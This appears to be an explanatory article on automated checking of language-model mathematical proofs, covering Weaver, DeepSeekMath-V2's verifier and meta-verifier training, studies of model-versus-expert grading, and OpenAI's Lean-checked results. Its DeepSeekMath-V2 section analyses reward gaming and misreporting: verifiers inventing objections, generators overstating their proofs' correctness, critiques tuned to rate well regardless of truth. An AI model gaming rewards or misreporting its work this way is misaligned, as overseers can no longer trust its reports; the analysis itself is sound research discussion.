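Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. This was 14.5% better than a single answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The paper also reports a 14.5% reduction in the generation-verification gap. Both figures presumably describe the same change in percentage points, since each point of accuracy gained over a single answer narrows the gap by one point.

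Running all the verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter scorer to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy while cutting verification compute by up to 99.97%. Once the ensemble has produced the training scores, then, a small scorer can reduce the shortfall on these tasks without written reasoning at selection time.

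### Which quantity shrank

In three of these studies, the verification gain shrank as models became better at answering. A smaller gain doesn't show whether the shortfall shrank too, because the shortfall also depends on pass@N. Only Weaver was designed to reduce the shortfall.

| Study | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Gain from a model's own scores | Fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-training |
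| *The Future of Facts* | Verification accuracy minus generation accuracy | Shrank as models saw a fact more often, but not consistently with more reasoning effort |
| Lu and colleagues | Gain from a model's own verdicts | Shrank after reasoning training, while the gain from checking other families grew |
| Feng and colleagues | Gain, as Song and colleagues define it | Fell by 26–40% after three models trained together |
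| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Selection shortfall | Fell by about 14.5 points with Weaver, compared with taking a single answer |

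## DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs and the checker's own objections

Heimdall's training rewards correct verdicts on problems with known answers. This doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer that a program can compare with a key, so a checker has to judge the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, check them, and check its own objections to them.

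DeepSeekMath-V2 also aims to keep proof checking ahead of proof writing as the model improves, which it calls maintaining the "generation-verification gap". A large gap in this sense is good, as is a large verification gain.

### A verifier trained on grades

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiad problems that ask for a proof. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2, the company's general model, wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then graded a sample of the proofs:

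- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified;
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or missing details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the flaws it finds and gives a grade. Its reward during reinforcement learning is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own grade and s is the expert's. If it gives 0.5 to a proof the expert graded 1, its reward is 0.5.

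This reward doesn't depend on which flaws the verifier lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because its seventh step omits a case. The verifier misses the omission, but the sloppy writing leads it to grade the proof 0.5 and object to the third step, which is valid. It still gets the full reward. If it had truthfully reported that it found no flaw, it would have given a grade of 1 and received only half the reward. Training on grades alone can therefore teach a verifier to make up objections to proofs that look doubtful.

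### A second check on the objections

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's critiques and trained a model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the proof contains what the critique attributes to it, whether each flaw is real, and whether the grade fits the flaws. A critique gets 0 if all its objections are unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they all hold up and the grade fits.

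The researchers then continued training the verifier, multiplying its reward by this rating. The table shows the effect for the proof that deserves 0.5, assuming that the meta-verifier rates every critique correctly:

| Flaws that the verifier reports | Its grade | Reward from the grade alone | Rating of the critique | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real omission | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real omission and an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
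| Only an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The verifier now gets a lower reward for inventing a flaw than for reporting none. The critique in the last row gets a full rating because the meta-verifier is instructed to pass any critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The second check therefore catches false alarms but not missed errors, which affect the reward only through the grade.

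This restriction makes the meta-verifier's task easier because it only has to examine specific objections and, under its prompt, doesn't have to solve the problem. Verifiers that re-solve the problem tend to fail when it is too hard for them, so a check that doesn't require a solution is useful on hard problems.

On proofs held out of training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate. The second check seems to have made the critiques more trustworthy, but the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so it may have learned to write objections that rate well whether or not they are true. Expert ratings of the new critiques would be better evidence.

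### Rewarding the generator for an accurate self-assessment

The generator starts as a copy of the verifier and learns to write proofs that the verifier grades highly. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

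reward = 0.76 × (verifier's grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The self-assessment score measures how close the generator's own grade is to the verifier's, multiplied by a meta-verification rating. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator gets 0.24 for describing its flaws accurately and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct. If the verifier gives it 0.5, an accurate self-assessment gets 0.62 and a claim that the proof is correct gets 0.50. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix flaws before answering.

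But this reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the generator finds a flaw that the verifier missed, it gets the full reward of 1 for claiming that the proof is correct, but at most 0.88 for reporting the flaw and grading its proof 0.5. Training therefore slightly discourages the generator from reporting errors that the verifier misses.

### Labelling new proofs by repeated checks

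As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs harder examples to learn from. People can label these, but it takes them longer and longer. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several model-written critiques of each proof to speed up their work, and later automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many separate critiques of a new proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the model makes several meta-verification checks. The critique counts as valid if most of these confirm it.
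3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade as its label.
4. If no critique contains a valid objection, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Suppose that each critique has a 20% chance of finding a certain error. Among 32 independent critiques, about six will find it, and the chance that none does is below 0.1%. A label based on all of them is therefore more reliable than one based on a single critique. The extra verification compute thus produces training data from which the next verifier can learn to find such errors at the first attempt.

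If the verifier never finds the errors in a flawed proof, the method gives the proof a score of 1, however many critiques the model writes. The next verifier trains on it as an example of a correct proof.

### Contest results and who graded them

In the main test, the final model wrote and checked its own proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In every round, it took the 64 proofs with the highest average grades, paired each with eight critiques (preferably ones that reported flaws), and wrote one revised proof for each proof-critique pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

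Each round therefore produces 512 revised proofs. If each also gets 64 critiques, a round takes about 33,000 critiques, and 16 rounds take over half a million for one problem.

| Contest | Problems solved completely | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
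| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

Both olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on the Putnam was 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs, but the paper doesn't name the experts or report any grading by the contests' own juries.

On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems from Google DeepMind, DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than DeepMind's own gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. Shao and colleagues write that "our experts" graded their model, while the other systems' scores came from the benchmark's developers. Both groups followed the same guidelines, but one may have graded more strictly than the other.

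In two other experiments, the final verifier graded the proofs. It gave the model's proofs of 91 in-house problems higher grades than proofs by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also graded the model's proofs of IMO shortlist problems higher after the model had revised them up to seven times. These results are much weaker evidence than the experts' grades, because the generator was trained to get high grades from an earlier version of this verifier.

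### Whether checking stays ahead of writing

The contest proofs are the best evidence that the verifier can be trusted. Experts fully accepted the proofs for 20 of the 24 problems, and all 20 had passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. But four failures are too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass every check.

People supplied the original grades and the ratings of critiques. In the last two rounds of training, though, the automated procedure produced all labels for new proofs. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure. A figure for proofs that got a 1 would be especially useful, because proofs with missed errors end up in that group.

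The verifier and generator might well miss the same errors. In each round, the generator starts as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. If the model treats a false lemma as true, it may use the lemma in a proof, accept it when checking, and reject a valid objection to it. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and accepted more wrong answers from similar models. Sixty-four checks by one model can all miss the same error, and training would then reward proofs that contain it.

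The training method may well have kept the verifier ahead of the proof generator on most olympiad problems, but the paper doesn't show that it can do so indefinitely. A better test would be to have outside mathematicians grade a random sample of proofs that passed every check, including proofs of problems harder than those used in training.

Outside experts have done similar checks on other systems. *LemmaBench* (2026) asked models to prove 240 research-level statements and used a language model as the judge. The judge accepted 7–12.3% of the proofs, depending on the generator. Experts reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and agreed with the judge in 67–83% of cases.

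That judge was not lenient. Suppose it accepts 100 of 1,000 proofs, 75 of which are correct, and rejects no correct ones. It then accepts only 25 of the 925 wrong proofs, a true negative rate of about 97%. A quarter of the accepted proofs are still wrong because so few of the attempts are correct. A verifier therefore has to be much stricter for research problems than for problems that the generator usually solves.

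OpenAI had a similar experience with First Proof, a set of ten research problems posed by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether answers to such problems are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct, but that one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong. The process had included checks by ChatGPT.

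### How closely models agree with expert graders

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared how models and experts graded 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted subtle errors into correct proofs, each meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points out of 7. Two experts graded the resulting solutions.

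The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises the square of the difference between two grades, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

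No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, a model has to work out a correct solution as well as grade the proof, and the best score was 0.53. DeepSeekMath-V2 has to work without them. The table shows results for four models that had both aids. The second column uses the most common of 16 grades, and the third shows how far those grades were above or below the experts' on average.

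| Model | Agreement with experts | Average difference, in points out of 7 | Agreement with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

Three of the four models graded too generously, which is the more harmful error if the grades are used as rewards. The last column shows results for MABGrader, a method in which the model first writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7. It then judges how fair each defence is, spending most of its checks on the promising ones. The improvement for Gemini and Qwen fits Shao and colleagues' view that judging a proposed critique is easier than grading from scratch. However, MABGrader needs a reference solution.

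With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little. Errors inserted into a correct proof may also be harder to spot than a model's natural errors, since the rest of the argument is sound. Some grading tasks are easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a grader doesn't need to be a strong model if it has a reference solution and only has to decide whether an olympiad proof passes or fails.

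Ospanov and colleagues also tried to avoid self-approval. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a larger set of flawed proofs and left that model out of the comparison, citing evidence that models are biased when they validate their own work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

New mathematical results have no reference solution or marking scheme. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

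By late November, about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof that the proof checker Lean had accepted, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI said that the results were at different stages of verification, warned that some of those without a formal proof might contain errors, and promised to fix problems quickly, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs.

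*New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that all three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. Three cases are too few to tell us much about the overall error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts that have no formal proof.

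Asking another model doesn't settle the matter. In an article republished by Superinteressante as *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results. It called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have found a real flaw, or just reacted to an extraordinary claim in a badly written paper. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) warns that model judges may become less reliable as new models develop new styles of writing proofs.

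### A formal proof compared with a model's judgment

Lean applies fixed rules of logic to each step of a proof, so neither persuasive wording nor the generator's misconceptions affect the result. One successful run is enough, whereas a model may approve a proof 64 times and miss the same error each time. Lean's true negative rate is practically 100%. But many correct proofs are never checked in Lean because someone has to translate them into formal language first, so the lack of a Lean proof is not evidence of an error.

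Lean also shows only that the formal statement is proved, so people still have to check that this statement means what the paper claims. But they don't have to check the proof themselves, which can save them a lot of work. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results, all with Lean proofs, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but a reader who only wants to know whether the results hold can read the formal statements and rely on Lean to check the proofs.

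Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a problem with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem can be true and the Lean proof valid while the written argument remains unchecked.

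Another dispute concerns what a formal theorem establishes. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the result checked in Lean establishes only a weaker kind of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly excludes. This is one critic's view, but Lean cannot settle it, because the dispute is about whether the formal statement answers the original question.

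Translating proofs into formal language may be becoming less of an obstacle. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Written critiques would still be useful even if formal proofs became routine, because a translation into Lean can fail either when the argument is wrong or when it is merely hard to formalise. A critique that identifies a real flaw shows that the argument is wrong.
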